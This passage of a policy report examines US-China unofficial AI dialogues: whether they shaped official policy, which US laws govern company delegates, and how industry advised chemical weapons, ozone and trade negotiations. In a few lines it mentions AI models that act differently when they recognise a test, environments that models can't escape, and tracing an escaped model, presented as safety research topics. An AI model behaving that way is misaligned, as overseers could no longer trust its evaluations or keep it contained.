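The governments clearly adopted two of the 12 proposals. Both called for official talks, which are about the easiest thing for governments to agree on. Geopolitechs described the May 2024 talks as "dialogue for the sake of dialogue".

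The Chinese safety institute was a partial success. In October 2024, participants in the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations dialogue suggested that China consider creating one, and four months later the China AI Safety and Development Association was established. Singer attributes it to a group of Chinese experts with international connections, who were responding to the Bletchley summit and the first American and British institutes. They had to design a body that could discuss extreme risks abroad and still suit politics at home. The delegates in Washington had probably endorsed an idea that influential people in China were already working on. The other half of the proposal was not carried out, because the international network of safety institutes launched in November 2024 without China.

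The official talks of 2026 have several possible causes. In October 2025 the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations dialogue had called for bilateral talks with "some urgency", and seven months later the presidents agreed to hold them. By November 2026 Bessent was describing the dialogue as launched, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. But MacCarthy and Schonander identify Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as the turning point. The announcement seems a more likely reason for a sceptical White House to act than a think-tank document from the previous autumn.

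It is also unclear whether the incident channel came from unofficial talks. Three months before the governments agreed on it, the National Committee on American Foreign Policy, a non-profit that holds unofficial conferences with Chinese experts, recommended high-level channels for maritime, space, cyber and AI incidents in its *US China Report 2026* (2026). The report gives its authors' own observations rather than a consensus of the participants. The AI channel that the governments announced in September matches one of these recommendations. But Washington had drafted its own proposal for a notification mechanism, and hotlines are a standard suggestion whenever two nuclear powers worry about accidents, so the match is weak evidence that officials took the idea from the conference.

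### What researchers know about transfer

Most research on whether ideas from unofficial talks reach official policy concerns other conflicts, especially in the Middle East and South Asia. In *Talking to the Enemy* (2007), Dalia Dassa Kaye of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, distinguished three possible effects of unofficial security dialogues: changing how participants think, helping them adapt outside ideas to debates at home, and passing ideas into official policy. Kaye found that the dialogues were more successful at changing participants' thinking than at changing policy, and advised against judging them by whether they produce a breakthrough.

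In a 2009 study, the political scientist Esra Çuhadar traced the effects of unofficial Israeli–Palestinian work on water and on Jerusalem on the official negotiations. She looked separately at how officials negotiated and what they agreed. In the US–China talks, Beran describes an effect on the negotiating process, because the White House learned how to present its ideas. Shanahan claims an effect on the outcome, a claim that needs much stronger evidence.

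Peter Jones, a Canadian scholar who has also organised unofficial dialogues, discusses transfer, the passing of ideas from such dialogues to governments, in *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* (2015). One difficulty is that participants who are close to officials can get a hearing but often think like officials, while more independent people may have fresher ideas but nobody to give them to. An engineer from a frontier AI developer could have either problem. A senior engineer may have excellent access to officials through the company but also have to defend its position.

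The effect of these talks is hard to measure, partly because the participants usually evaluate the talks themselves. In 2025 the digital economy delegates called Track II conversations "even more indispensable" and recommended holding at least as many of them. They may have been right, but few people who take part in such talks would conclude that they were pointless. Funders have a similar bias, as Forrest's praise for the glossary suggests.

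The records that could correct this bias are mostly secret. A historian could use them to check whether an official memo cited the Brookings–Tsinghua talks before Lima, and whether a Chinese official changed position after reading a report from Tsinghua. Under American law, the public cannot request records from the Biden White House until 2030, and the most sensitive ones can stay closed for longer. China may never open its files on nuclear policy.

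There is also no comparison case to show whether Biden and Xi would have made the same statement in 2024 without the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. The nearest substitute is to compare what the experts agreed on with what the leaders took up. By early 2024 the two teams had also agreed that AI weapons should comply with the laws of war and remain under human oversight. In Lima the presidents announced only the nuclear principle, the one the White House had been publicly pursuing since 2023. This suggests that government interest decided which idea advanced, although one case isn't enough to establish that.

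A joint project by two Washington think tanks supports the same conclusion. CSIS's *Advancing U.S.-China Coordination amid Strategic Competition* draws on Cold War case studies, workshops and a Track II dialogue on agriculture. It observes that past rivals cooperated where doing so "squarely served national interests". If that is true, a dialogue on a subject where cooperation serves both countries' interests will often precede an agreement, whether or not it helped to cause one.

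### What unofficial talks achieve

Unofficial talks have probably helped the two governments do things they were already inclined to do. Beran's account is the best evidence for this, and the nuclear understanding is a plausible second example. None of these cases provides good evidence that an unofficial dialogue persuaded either government to do something it had opposed. For example, delegates from both countries supported the chip recommendation of 2023, but Washington kept its controls.

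Scott Kennedy, who takes part in such talks, told NPR that they give each side a "road map" of the other's views and likely reactions. In his account, they can gain time and prepare for new official contacts, but they can't replace political leadership or solve the largest problems by themselves. Kyle Chan of Brookings said in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) that official talks matter a lot because they show that Beijing's leaders approve of discussing AI at all.

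Bad relations between the governments also limit what the experts can do. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua said at the 2025 webinar that the Brookings dialogue had met its original aim of building understanding among participants. But she called its progress limited to some degree, and said each new round of sanctions made the meetings harder. The dialogue continued when official contacts stopped, but it could do little about the reasons they stopped.

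Comparing recommendations with government action would miss some effects. In the early rounds, the Brookings and Tsinghua teams exchanged memos on how AI systems can fail. Meserole said these helped answer people who wanted to rush military AI into use because they assumed the other country didn't understand the dangers and wouldn't be careful. If he is right, the dialogue strengthened an argument for caution within each country without any agreement between the governments. That could be valuable, but the evidence is again a participant's own judgement.

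### What company participation adds

There is no good evidence that company participation has made unofficial talks more influential with either government. The two cases where influence is most plausible concerned nuclear decisions and military contacts, and neither is known to have involved a company delegate. The Geneva meetings had the most staff from frontier developers, but nobody has traced a government decision to those meetings.

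This is weaker evidence against inviting companies than it may seem. Nuclear and military talks didn't need people who train commercial models, so they can't show what such people would add to a discussion of safety tests. Developers have also had few chances to show what they could contribute, because the governments never took up the digital economy delegates' proposals to include them.

The spam project is the best indication of what engineers can contribute. They produced specific practices that companies could use without a treaty, and they complained about problems that other engineers were able to fix. In the China Daily article, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested exchanges on similarly practical AI problems, such as how to test a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test, or how to build an environment that a model can't escape. Developers have direct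 experience of both problems.

A dialogue on those subjects might succeed without changing government policy if an American and a Chinese developer each improved their tests as a result. If the companies published their testing methods before and after the talks, outsiders could check for such improvements more easily than they can check whether talks influenced a president. The spam group published its list of practices, but outsiders can't tell from the list who followed them.

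## What US law counts as lobbying, foreign agency or private diplomacy

No American law deals specifically with executives in unofficial talks. The Lobbying Disclosure Act covers people paid to influence American officials, the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) covers people who act in the United States for a foreign interest, and the Logan Act forbids some private dealings with foreign governments. Most of what a company engineer does at a Track II meeting falls outside all three laws. Export controls and competition law are more likely to limit what the engineer may say there.

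### Lobbying American officials

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires organisations that lobby the federal government to register and report, but restricts very little of what they say. The act's definitions, reproduced on the U.S. Senate's *Definitions* page, define a "lobbying contact" as a communication to a covered official, on behalf of a client or employer, about legislation, government policy or the administration of matters such as contracts and licences. Covered officials include the president, everyone in the Executive Office of the President, senior political appointees, and members of Congress and their staff. They do not include most career civil servants or any Chinese officials, so an executive's conversation with a minister in Beijing is not lobbying under the act.

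A company has to register only if it employs a lobbyist and its lobbying spending exceeds a threshold, which rose to $16,000 a quarter in January 2025. The U.S. House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) defines a lobbyist as someone who makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least 20% of their working time for that client on lobbying, including preparation, over any three months. For an executive who works 50 hours a week, 20% is about 130 hours a quarter, so a few dinners and phone calls would fall well short.

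The guidance gives an example of a law firm with two lawyers working for the same client. One contacts officials but spends only 15% of her time on lobbying. The other spends 25% of his time on it but never contacts an official. Neither counts as a lobbyist, so the firm doesn't have to register for that client, however much it earns from the work.

Large technology companies employ full-time lobbyists, so they are already registered. Their quarterly reports list those lobbyists, the issues they worked on, the agencies they contacted and the company's total spending on lobbying. The companies don't have to name the officials contacted or give meeting dates, and an executive who spends less than 20% of their time on lobbying isn't listed.

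Some communications from technical experts to US officials don't count as lobbying contacts. Testimony to Congress is exempt, as is anything published and anything said on a formal federal advisory committee. Written answers to an official's request for specific information are also exempt. If a White House official asked how long it takes to trace an escaped model, an engineer could answer by email under that exception, but the same answer by phone would not be covered.

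### Acting for a foreign principal

The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) of 1938 requires agents of foreign principals to register within ten days of becoming agents and to report on their work every six months. A foreign principal can be a government, a political party, a company or an individual. Someone becomes its agent by acting at its "order, request, or under the direction or control" and doing certain things in the United States. These include trying to influence officials or the public on American policy, and representing the principal's interests before the US government.

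The word "request" causes most of the difficulty for executives. *FARA A Guide for the Perplexed* (2026), by the Washington law firm Covington, explains that a person can become an agent without a contract or fee, and that a simple request from a foreign official could be enough. The courts have narrowed this a little. In 1982 a federal appeals court in New York, ruling on an Irish-American fundraising group, placed a "request" somewhere between a command and a plea. A request is more likely to create an agency relationship if the foreign principal singled out particular people and asked them to take a specific action.

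An executive who argues for their own company's sales does not become China's agent just because Beijing wants the same thing. A harder case arose in 2021, when the Chinese embassy sent letters asking selected companies to lobby against specific bills. A company could more easily argue that it was acting for itself if it had already opposed those bills for months than if it started the week after the letter arrived.

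FARA's commercial exemption covers private, nonpolitical work that promotes genuine trade. Caplin & Drysdale's *Justice Department Releases Foreign Agent Advisory Letters* (2018) describes a firm that a foreign embassy hired to introduce an official to defence and cybersecurity industry leaders. The Justice Department considered the introductions commercial and did not require the firm to register.

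A related exemption covers even political work if it does not mainly serve a foreign interest. In one case summarised in FARA.us' *FARA Advisory Opinion Index*, a US conglomerate planned two joint ventures with a foreign company and agreed to obtain the American approvals. The department found that the conglomerate was the foreign company's agent but was exempt, because the ventures served both countries' interests about equally and no foreign government directed the work. Morrison Foerster's *New Advisory Opinions Expand FARA's Reach* warns that the department still interprets this exemption narrowly.

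The lobbying exemption lets someone who lobbies for a foreign company register under the Lobbying Disclosure Act instead of the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which is much less work. It is not meant for people who lobby for a foreign government or political party.

### Whether a convener could be a foreign agent

Organisers of dialogues may have more reason to worry about FARA than their guests. In a letter, the Justice Department (2012) told an unnamed American charity that it would have to register if it carried out its proposed work, which included convening panels on behalf of a foreign ministry and hosting the foreign government's officials in Washington. The panels would bring together former officials, think-tank analysts, "knowledgeable corporate figures" and officials from the foreign government, a guest list very close to that of a Track 1.5 dialogue.

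In a later case in the FARA.us index, an American non-profit planned to co-host a conference abroad with a foreign research institute and pay the travel costs of American policymakers. The Justice Department told it to register as well. That opinion is a weaker precedent than it looks, because their agreement expressly made one organisation the other's agent.

FARA also exempts purely academic work, but the exemption ends once the agent engages in political activity for the foreign principal. Inside Political Law's *DOJ Releases FARA Advisory Opinions That Scrutinize Nonprofit Activity* (2022) describes a vice-president of a private foreign university who had to register for promoting the university's priorities to American officials. A Tsinghua professor who presents a paper in Washington probably does not have to register, but might have to after urging a change in chip policy in meetings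 in Congress at the university's request.

The American conveners of the AI dialogues are in a better position than the charity in the 2012 letter. Brookings, for example, sets its agenda jointly with Tsinghua and has taken money from foundations rather than a Chinese ministry. The Justice Department removes names from its opinions before publishing them, so outsiders can't tell whether any convener of a US–China dialogue has asked for advice.

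### The Wynn case and enforcement since 2025

The closest real case to an executive carrying a message between governments involves Steve Wynn, who then ran the casino company Wynn Resorts. According to the Justice Department, Sun Lijun, a Chinese vice-minister of public security, asked Wynn in 2017 to get the United States to cancel the visa of a Chinese businessman who had sought asylum there, or remove him some other way. Wynn passed the request to President Trump over dinner and by phone. The department alleged that he did it to protect his casinos in Macau, a Chinese territory.

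The Justice Department advised Steve Wynn in 2018 to register as a foreign agent. He disputed that he had to, and in 2022 the department sued to compel him, in its first such civil suit in more than three decades. A federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the department in June 2024. It held that the duty to register ends when the agent stops acting for the foreign principal, and Wynn had stopped in October 2017, so the judges didn't have to decide whether he had been an agent. Bloomberg Law's *US Loses Appeal on Steve Wynn Foreign-Lobbying Case* (2024) reported that the department had warned such a ruling would invite "gamesmanship".

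King & Spalding's *Attorney General of the United States v. Wynn* (2024) concludes that once someone has stopped acting as a foreign agent, the only practical remedy left is criminal prosecution, which carries up to five years in prison. In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi limited criminal charges under FARA to conduct that resembles traditional espionage, making prosecution less likely, according to Saul Ewing's *The Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2026). Someone who delivered one message for a foreign ministry and then stopped would therefore have faced little risk of prosecution.

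The signals since then have been mixed. In September 2025 Trump ordered agencies to investigate non-profits and some Americans with close foreign ties for violations of FARA, FARA.us reports. In May 2026 a Miami jury convicted a former congressman, David Rivera, of failing to register. In August the Justice Department said it was considering a final rule to widen the exemptions that corporations and law firms commonly use, but it gave no date, according to Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026).

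On 16 September 2026, eight days before Xi dined at the White House, the Justice Department issued a public reminder of the penalties for unregistered foreign agents. The law firm Wiley's alert *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* suggests that more enforcement may follow. The reminder also covered section 951 of the federal criminal code, which punishes people who act in the United States as agents of a foreign government without notifying the attorney general. Section 951 requires an agreement to work under that government's direction or control, so passing on a message as a favour is less likely to break it. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, so an executive could be charged under a later administration.

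### The Logan Act

The Logan Act is the law people usually mention when a private citizen meets a foreign leader. Congress passed it in 1799, after George Logan, a Philadelphia doctor, went to France on his own peace mission. It prohibits American citizens anywhere in the world from communicating with a foreign government without the authority of the United States if they intend to influence that government's conduct in a dispute with the United States, or "to defeat the measures of the United States". The maximum sentence is three years in prison.

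Prosecutors have obtained two known indictments under the Logan Act in more than two centuries, and no convictions. In 1803 a grand jury indicted Francis Flournoy, a Kentucky farmer, over a newspaper article that called for a separate western nation allied with France. The second indictment, in 1852, was against Jonas Levy, a businessman who had written to Mexico's president urging him to reject a treaty that would have let American investors build a railway. Levy was planning a competing railway himself. The case failed because prosecutors couldn't get the original letter. In 1964 a federal judge in New York doubted that the act's vague wording was constitutional.

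Taken literally, the Logan Act might cover an American delegate who argues with a Chinese official about export controls. But a prosecution would be hard to win, especially if the organisers had briefed the Pentagon first, as they did before the 2024 meeting in Thailand. The act also lets citizens ask a foreign government to remedy harm it has done them, so Micron's managers could complain to the Chinese government about its 2023 restrictions on their memory chips.

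### Sharing technical knowledge

Under the Export Administration Regulations, an American engineer who explains controlled technology to a foreign national has exported it, even if both are in Washington. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The rules treat it as an export to the listener's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, unless the listener is a permanent resident of the United States. The controls still apply to the technology if the meeting is held abroad, in Singapore for example.

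Whether the engineer needs a licence depends on the subject and the listener. The engineer needs one to share design details of the most advanced AI chips with China. Much of what a safety engineer knows about testing software can be shared without one, even if it is unpublished, because it is not on the control list. But the Commerce Department also keeps an Entity List of organisations that generally can't receive anything subject to the regulations without a licence. In January 2025 it added Zhipu, the Chinese developer now called Z.ai. An American could therefore be free to describe an unpublished test to a professor from an unlisted university but need a licence to describe it to a Z.ai engineer at the same meeting.

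This is a problem for anyone who wants more Chinese developers at these meetings, because the engineers who could compare methods with OpenAI's staff may work for companies that OpenAI's lawyers would tell the staff to avoid.

Published information is exempt if it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, for example in a journal, on a website or at a conference that any interested person can attend. Presenting a new result in a closed dialogue doesn't make it exempt, because that isn't publication. The results of basic research that scientists intend to publish are generally exempt too, which protects university researchers more than company staff with trade secrets.

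The rules can also change quickly for a single company, as they did for Nvidia with the H20 and Anthropic with Fable 5. A delegate who checked the rules when accepting an invitation would be wise to check again before travelling. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

### When rivals discuss slowing down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to delay their next models by six months, customers could argue that the two had conspired to hold back a better product. The most serious violations are crimes punishable by up to ten years in prison.

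Good intentions are a weak defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional association that barred engineers from competing on price because it feared that cheap work would be dangerous. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was unsafe. A court might treat an agreement to slow AI development more leniently than price-fixing and weigh its benefits, but this is untested, and few company lawyers would want to take the risk.

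Rivals can still discuss many things. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has protected companies that jointly ask the government for a rule, even one that would reduce competition. *Pacing the Frontier*, which came from employees, was legally safe because it asked Washington to act. Each company can also decide to slow down on its own, as long as it isn't carrying out a private deal. In a 2014 statement, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise competition concerns. Warnings about dangerous model behaviour are fairly similar, although the statement doesn't mention them.

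Sam Altman's proposal for agreed triggers for slowing AI development is riskier under antitrust law. Engineers from several companies could work out how to measure whether a model had reached a trigger, but if the companies promised one another to stop training at that point, they would come much closer to what the Sherman Act forbids. The companies would be safer if the government ordered them to stop.

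### An example with four meetings

Suppose Ellis, an American citizen, is a vice-president of a US company that trains frontier models and sells AI chips. On Monday she attends a Track II dialogue in Beijing, where she explains how her company tests models for dangerous abilities. A delegate from a rival American developer suggests that both firms delay their next training run. On Tuesday Ellis meets a Chinese vice-minister of commerce, who tells her that China would let customers buy her company's chips if the United States dropped one of its restrictions.

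Back in Washington, she repeats this to an official on the National Security Council staff. A week later she and the company's registered lobbyist ask a political appointee at the Commerce Department to grant the company's licence to sell chips in China.

| Step | Does US law require disclosure? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Track II dialogue | No | Nothing needs registering, but Ellis may not reveal controlled technology without a licence or agree to the delay |
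| Meeting with the vice-minister | No | The Logan Act could apply in theory if she tried to influence China's side of a dispute |
| Message to the White House | Uncertain | FARA probably applies if the vice-minister asked her to deliver it |
| Request for a chip licence | Probably, but only in the company's lobbying report | An exception for confidential proceedings might apply |

Ellis's conversation with the vice-minister is lawful if she describes her company's products and listens. Advising him to withhold rare earths until Washington loosened its controls would fit the wording of the Logan Act quite well, though the record suggests that nobody would prosecute her.

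Whether Ellis had to register for carrying the message depends on what the vice-minister said and whom she was acting for. If he asked her to take the offer to the White House and she did so for him, she was probably his ministry's agent and should have registered. The commercial exemption would not apply, because an offer to trade one government's policy for another's is political. The lobbying exemption would not apply either, because the offer came from a government. Morrison Foerster's *A Win for Wynn* confirms that lobbying at a foreign government's request, on a matter of interest to that government, can require registration.

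If he only described China's position, and Ellis mentioned it later while arguing her own company's case, she probably wasn't his agent. She would also have a good defence if the White House had asked her before the trip to report what she heard. Two witnesses to the same conversation in Beijing could disagree about which of these had happened.

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, the White House conversation is a lobbying contact if Ellis was speaking for the company about chip policy. With the Commerce meeting, that would make two contacts. If she spends less than 20% of her time on lobbying, she still isn't a lobbyist, and the company's report wouldn't name her.

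The Commerce meeting also counts as a lobbying contact, since the act expressly covers licences and a senior appointee is a covered official. The company's report should list the lobbyist, the issue and the department. A call to a career licensing officer would not count. The act also exempts communications with the responsible agency about a proceeding that the agency must by law keep confidential. Export law generally keeps licence applications confidential, so a lawyer could argue that the exception covers the whole meeting. The exception wouldn't cover the same request made to the White House, which doesn't process applications.

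### Rules for the Chinese side

Chinese delegates have to consider China's state secrets and counter-espionage laws as well as its 2017 intelligence law. In 2023 China widened the counter-espionage law to protect documents and data "related to national security and interests", a phrase broad enough to make a careful engineer avoid discussing a model's failures with foreigners at all.

In October 2026 China's commerce ministry drafted export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, as ChinaTalk reported in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). It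 is less clear whether an engineer explaining a listed technology at a closed meeting counts as an export.

Both countries make exceptions for public information, so delegates who compare published safety tests run the least legal risk on either side.

### What critics mean by lobbying

The Lobbying Disclosure Act defines lobbying much more narrowly than critics do, who use the word for almost any case of a company using its access to get a policy it wants. The act does not cover an executive's conversation with a Chinese minister, or a developer's effort to steer a Track II agenda towards its competitors' weaknesses, unless a covered American official is present and the talk turns to US policy. Anthropic's public paper asking for tighter chip controls is exempt because anyone can read it.

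Jensen Huang's bargaining with Trump over the government's share of H200 sales is closer to the legal definition of lobbying, because the president is a covered official and the terms of a licence are a covered subject. But Huang would count as a lobbyist only if such work took up at least a fifth of his time. Nvidia's $10 million campaign for chip exports is easier to trace, because the company has to report what it spends on lobbying.

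The act also covers people critics rarely have in mind. A safety researcher employed by a non-profit who spends two days a week pressing Congress for stricter model testing could well be a lobbyist. A chip executive who spends one evening with the president is not, because the test depends on time, contacts and money rather than motive.

A company can therefore truthfully say that its executive is not a lobbyist under federal law, even if the executive lobbied in the ordinary sense. Checking the federal register would not settle whether lobbying took place. The public learned how Trump and Huang arrived at 25% because Huang described it to House members. Nvidia did not have to disclose the conversation in its lobbying reports.

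## Rules under which industry has joined other negotiations

US law does not regulate most of what a company delegate does in a dialogue, so tighter limits would have to come from the conveners or the two governments. Officials in other negotiations have also needed knowledge from companies with money at stake. Chemical companies helped design the inspections for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Industry experts sit on the technical panels of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. Company representatives also advise US trade negotiators, and some can read confidential proposals.

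### Chemical companies and weapons inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, bans chemical weapons and lets international inspectors into ordinary chemical plants, because many ingredients of these weapons also have civilian uses. Inspectors had to see enough to detect violations without gaining access to trade secrets, and few diplomats knew what a plant manager would need to keep confidential.

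Some American chemical companies had made chemical weapons in the First World War and successfully lobbied the Senate against ratifying the 1925 ban on their use, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for Congress. By 1978, however, the industry's main trade association supported a full ban, because its members no longer made the weapons, opposing a ban would have looked terrible, and they preferred to help shape the treaty rather than have one imposed on them.

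The association, which represented 180 companies with more than 90% of American production capacity, set up a work group of senior executives from ten large firms. They met US officials regularly to discuss unresolved points in the negotiations. A conference in Canberra in September 1989 brought in foreign companies too. About 400 delegates from more than 60 countries attended, and the industry representatives among them represented about 95% of the world's chemical production capacity. An international industry forum that grew out of the conference met regularly in Geneva, where the diplomats were negotiating.

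The companies advised the governments, which made the decisions. The Office of Technology Assessment does not mention declarations of interest or any right for executives to read drafts. A trade association's delegates were clearly not neutral experts, though an individual's shareholdings would have been less obvious.

Unofficial meetings also helped the chemical weapons negotiations. Trapp (2012), in *Civil Society, Chemical Industry and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, describes workshops that Pugwash, an international movement of scientists, had held since 1974, where negotiators and experts discussed issues that were not ready for formal talks. The programme included visits to chemical plants in West Germany, the United States and Sweden in the late 1970s, and later in the Netherlands and East Germany. These workshops are probably the closest precedent for a Track II dialogue on AI with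 company engineers. Governments also tried out inspections. The records of the Conference on Disarmament, which negotiated the treaty, list an Australian paper from February 1992 on a trial inspection of a chemical facility.

The companies asked for more inspections than the negotiators had planned. The negotiators had intended to concentrate on plants that made specific dual-use chemicals, and most of those plants were in Western countries. In June 1991 the American association and its foreign counterparts proposed opening every plant able to make chemical weapons or their ingredients to random inspection. This would make cheating harder and spread the burden to the Western companies' competitors.

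In return they wanted procedures that protected trade secrets, and got many of them. For plants making the most widely used of the listed chemicals, the treaty requires 120 hours' notice of a routine inspection, limits each inspection to 24 hours and allows at most two a year. Companies can also cover sensitive equipment.

Governments then narrowed the proposal. Washington had liked it at first but became worried about sensitive military sites, and some developing countries wanted to protect their young chemical industries. US negotiators often cited companies' trade secrets, but the Office of Technology Assessment says protecting national security secrets was a much greater problem. In AI talks, officials could similarly use a developer's trade secrets as an excuse to refuse an inspection they disliked for other reasons.

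Critics thought the treaty still burdened business too much. At a 1997 hearing recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, opponents objected to the cost of the new rules and the risk that foreign competitors would use inspections for industrial espionage. The Office of Technology Assessment had judged that inspections might increase that risk only slightly, because spies had many other methods.

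It had also found that reporting would burden small companies more, and a work group of ten large firms was not an obvious choice to defend them. Even so, a trade association with over 260 mostly small members supported ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*.

ICCA, the chemical industry's international council, later described its support throughout the negotiations as "full and unconditional", but according to the 1993 study, the industry's endorsement depended on careful inspection procedures. Those conditions were reasonable, but companies can forget how hard they bargained once a treaty is popular.

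*Governing dual-use technologies*, a 2024 study of security agreements and their lessons for AI, also covers a less successful case, the Biological Weapons Convention. Washington rejected a proposed verification system for that treaty, partly because inspections might expose companies' proprietary information. Industry's knowledge doesn't guarantee a compromise if the companies or their government would rather have no inspections.

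### Industry experts on the ozone panels

The Montreal Protocol has much more detailed rules. Its Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) advises governments on whether industries can replace chemicals that damage the ozone layer or, more recently, warm the climate. The panel had 21 members in July 2026, and more than 150 volunteer experts worked on its committees and temporary groups, according to TEAP's *2026 Progress Report* (2026).

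Under the UN Environment Programme's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel*, governments nominate the panel's members and jointly appoint them for up to four years at a time. The co-chairs of the panel's committees appoint other experts after consulting the relevant governments. Members serve as individuals and may not take instructions from a government or company. They answer governments' technical questions but may not recommend policy.

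Every member must declare relevant jobs, shares, patents and research grants each year, including those of a partner or dependant. Members must also say who pays for their participation and report any material change within 30 days. They may withhold commercially confidential information from a declaration, but must then say so and stay out of all discussion of related topics.

A panel member with a conflict of interest may have to leave the room for only one topic, or may join the discussion but not the decision. Even a member who has stepped aside can answer questions if the panel asks.

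The declarations on UNEP's *Medical and Chemical TOC Members* page show how close to industry some members are. One co-chair is a senior manager at AGC, a Japanese company that makes several of the regulated chemicals and pays for the manager's participation. A member works for AstraZeneca, which makes inhalers that use such chemicals. Another co-chair's public form mentions unpaid work for a Chinese association of fluorine and silicone producers, but two paragraphs later the entry under "employment, consultancy, directorship or other positions" is "None". This looks like a mistake, because the rules also cover unpaid positions.

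The meetings are closed to observers, and only members and people they designate can read the drafts. Members sometimes see other companies' secrets. According to TEAP's *May 2026 Progress Report* (2026), Canada submitted confidential information in 2026 about a patented technology for destroying these chemicals, and the medical and chemicals committee evaluated it. The code of conduct forbids members to profit from what they learn, but members who work for a competitor will still have the information.

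Industry experts helped solve practical problems with replacing CFCs, the chemicals once common in spray cans and refrigerators. Gareau (2010), in *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out*, points out that industry scientists made up most of the CFC expert panels and that the biggest producers benefited from the change because they could sell patented substitutes, some of which earned up to ten times as much as CFCs. The treaty kept CFC producers off the main panel at first, though it allowed them on the committees.

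The work on methyl bromide, a pesticide used on strawberries and tomatoes, went much worse. Its producers had joined the committee from the beginning and had no substitutes to sell. The 65-member committee's 1994 report was vague, and many manufacturers and users attacked it anyway. By 1995 most members thought production could be halved by 2001, but some thought it could be eliminated and others thought it could be cut by only a few per cent. The panel recommended a smaller committee. Leaders of the process said they had met the obstruction they once expected from CFC producers but never experienced.

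The US government, as well as the experts, was an obstacle to the phase-out. By 1998 the committee had found alternatives for 95% of uses, even though some of its members were allies of the growers. But the growers still got an exemption through their government, which at one point threatened to leave the treaty. The exemption allowed almost 10,000 tonnes for strawberries and tomatoes in 2005, when the phase-out was supposed to be complete.

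Exemption requests fell from 18,600 tonnes in 2005 to three tonnes for 2025, according to TEAP's *May 2024 Progress Report* (2024). No one requested an exemption in 2026. The delay lasted about 20 years. Quarantine and pre-shipment uses, which total roughly 8,000 tonnes a year, are still exempt.

The panel's current conflict-of-interest rules date from 2012, long after the worst of the dispute over methyl bromide. UNEP's text of the decision lists public confidence in the panel's integrity as a reason governments adopted them. Better declarations of interest would not have made methyl bromide producers support a ban, since everyone already knew their commercial interest. A rule that let producers answer questions but not help write the conclusions might have helped more.

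### Company advisers in US trade talks

The Trade Act of 1974 created the American system of private trade advisers. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment described a senior committee that advised the US trade representative directly, and below it 17 committees for particular industries and three for standards, customs and intellectual property. The president appoints the senior committee, which may have up to 45 members and must include representatives of interests such as labour and consumers. The trade representative and the commerce secretary choose the industry committees. In 2014 The Washington Post counted 566 advisers in the whole system, about 85% of them from companies or trade associations.

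Advisers with security clearances can read confidential American proposals while negotiators are still working on them. Industry advisers are appointed to represent their industries, so they don't have to file the financial disclosures required of experts whom the government appoints for their independent judgement. Negotiators don't have to follow the advisers' advice but must tell them about significant departures from it. After the talks, the advisers' committees report to the president and Congress on the result.

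This helps negotiators with practical details. For example, before the other country agrees to the text, a chemical company's adviser can tell a negotiator that a tariff category leaves out the product it was meant to cover. The final reports also put each industry's opinion on record, which a state dinner does not.

The main complaint is that companies get too much information about negotiations compared with everyone else. In 2012, during talks on the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a large trade agreement, Senator Ron Wyden protested that corporate representatives knew details that most members of Congress did not. Environmental groups sued for seats on two forest products committees and won in 1999. In 2008, however, a federal appeals court in California refused to order seats for public health advocates, because the law gave judges no usable standard for deciding whether a committee was balanced.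 A requirement for balance is hard to enforce unless the rules state how many seats each group gets.

The Obama administration barred registered lobbyists from trade advisory committees in 2010, and several of them sued. After an appeals court revived their case in 2014, the government let lobbyists serve again to represent particular interests. The ban had also missed many of the people it was meant to exclude, because executives who lobby only occasionally aren't registered.

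The 1993 study identified the chemicals trade committee as a possible channel for advice on the weapons treaty, but said it was unclear whether the committee had the legal authority to give that advice. A trade committee that advised Scott Bessent on AI safety could face the same doubt, even though Bessent handles both trade and AI safety.

### Rules that AI dialogues could borrow

A convener could publish participants' names, employers and funding sources but keep their remarks private. The ozone panel does roughly this. The digital economy dialogue publishes its delegates' names but not its donors.

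Disclosing which companies sent people to a meeting reduces candour and perhaps attendance. An engineer may speak less freely about a failed safety test, because a journalist who hears about the failure could guess the source. A Chinese engineer might refuse to come at all. Nobody seems to have measured this effect in AI dialogues, and the ozone panel's experience may not be a good guide because the chemistry it dealt with was fairly settled.

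Waiting six months or a year to publish the names would help, but by then outsiders could no longer object to an unbalanced list. Naming the donors should do less damage, since a donor doesn't have to admit a mistake in front of a rival, though some donors might stop giving.

**Declarations of interest.** *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) recommends learning from the UN's climate panel, whose experts must declare conflicts of interest at the start. An AI dialogue would need to ask current staff, former executives and professors about their shares, consulting clients and pending licence applications. The ozone rules cover only current interests, so a former executive who had sold every share would have nothing to declare under them.

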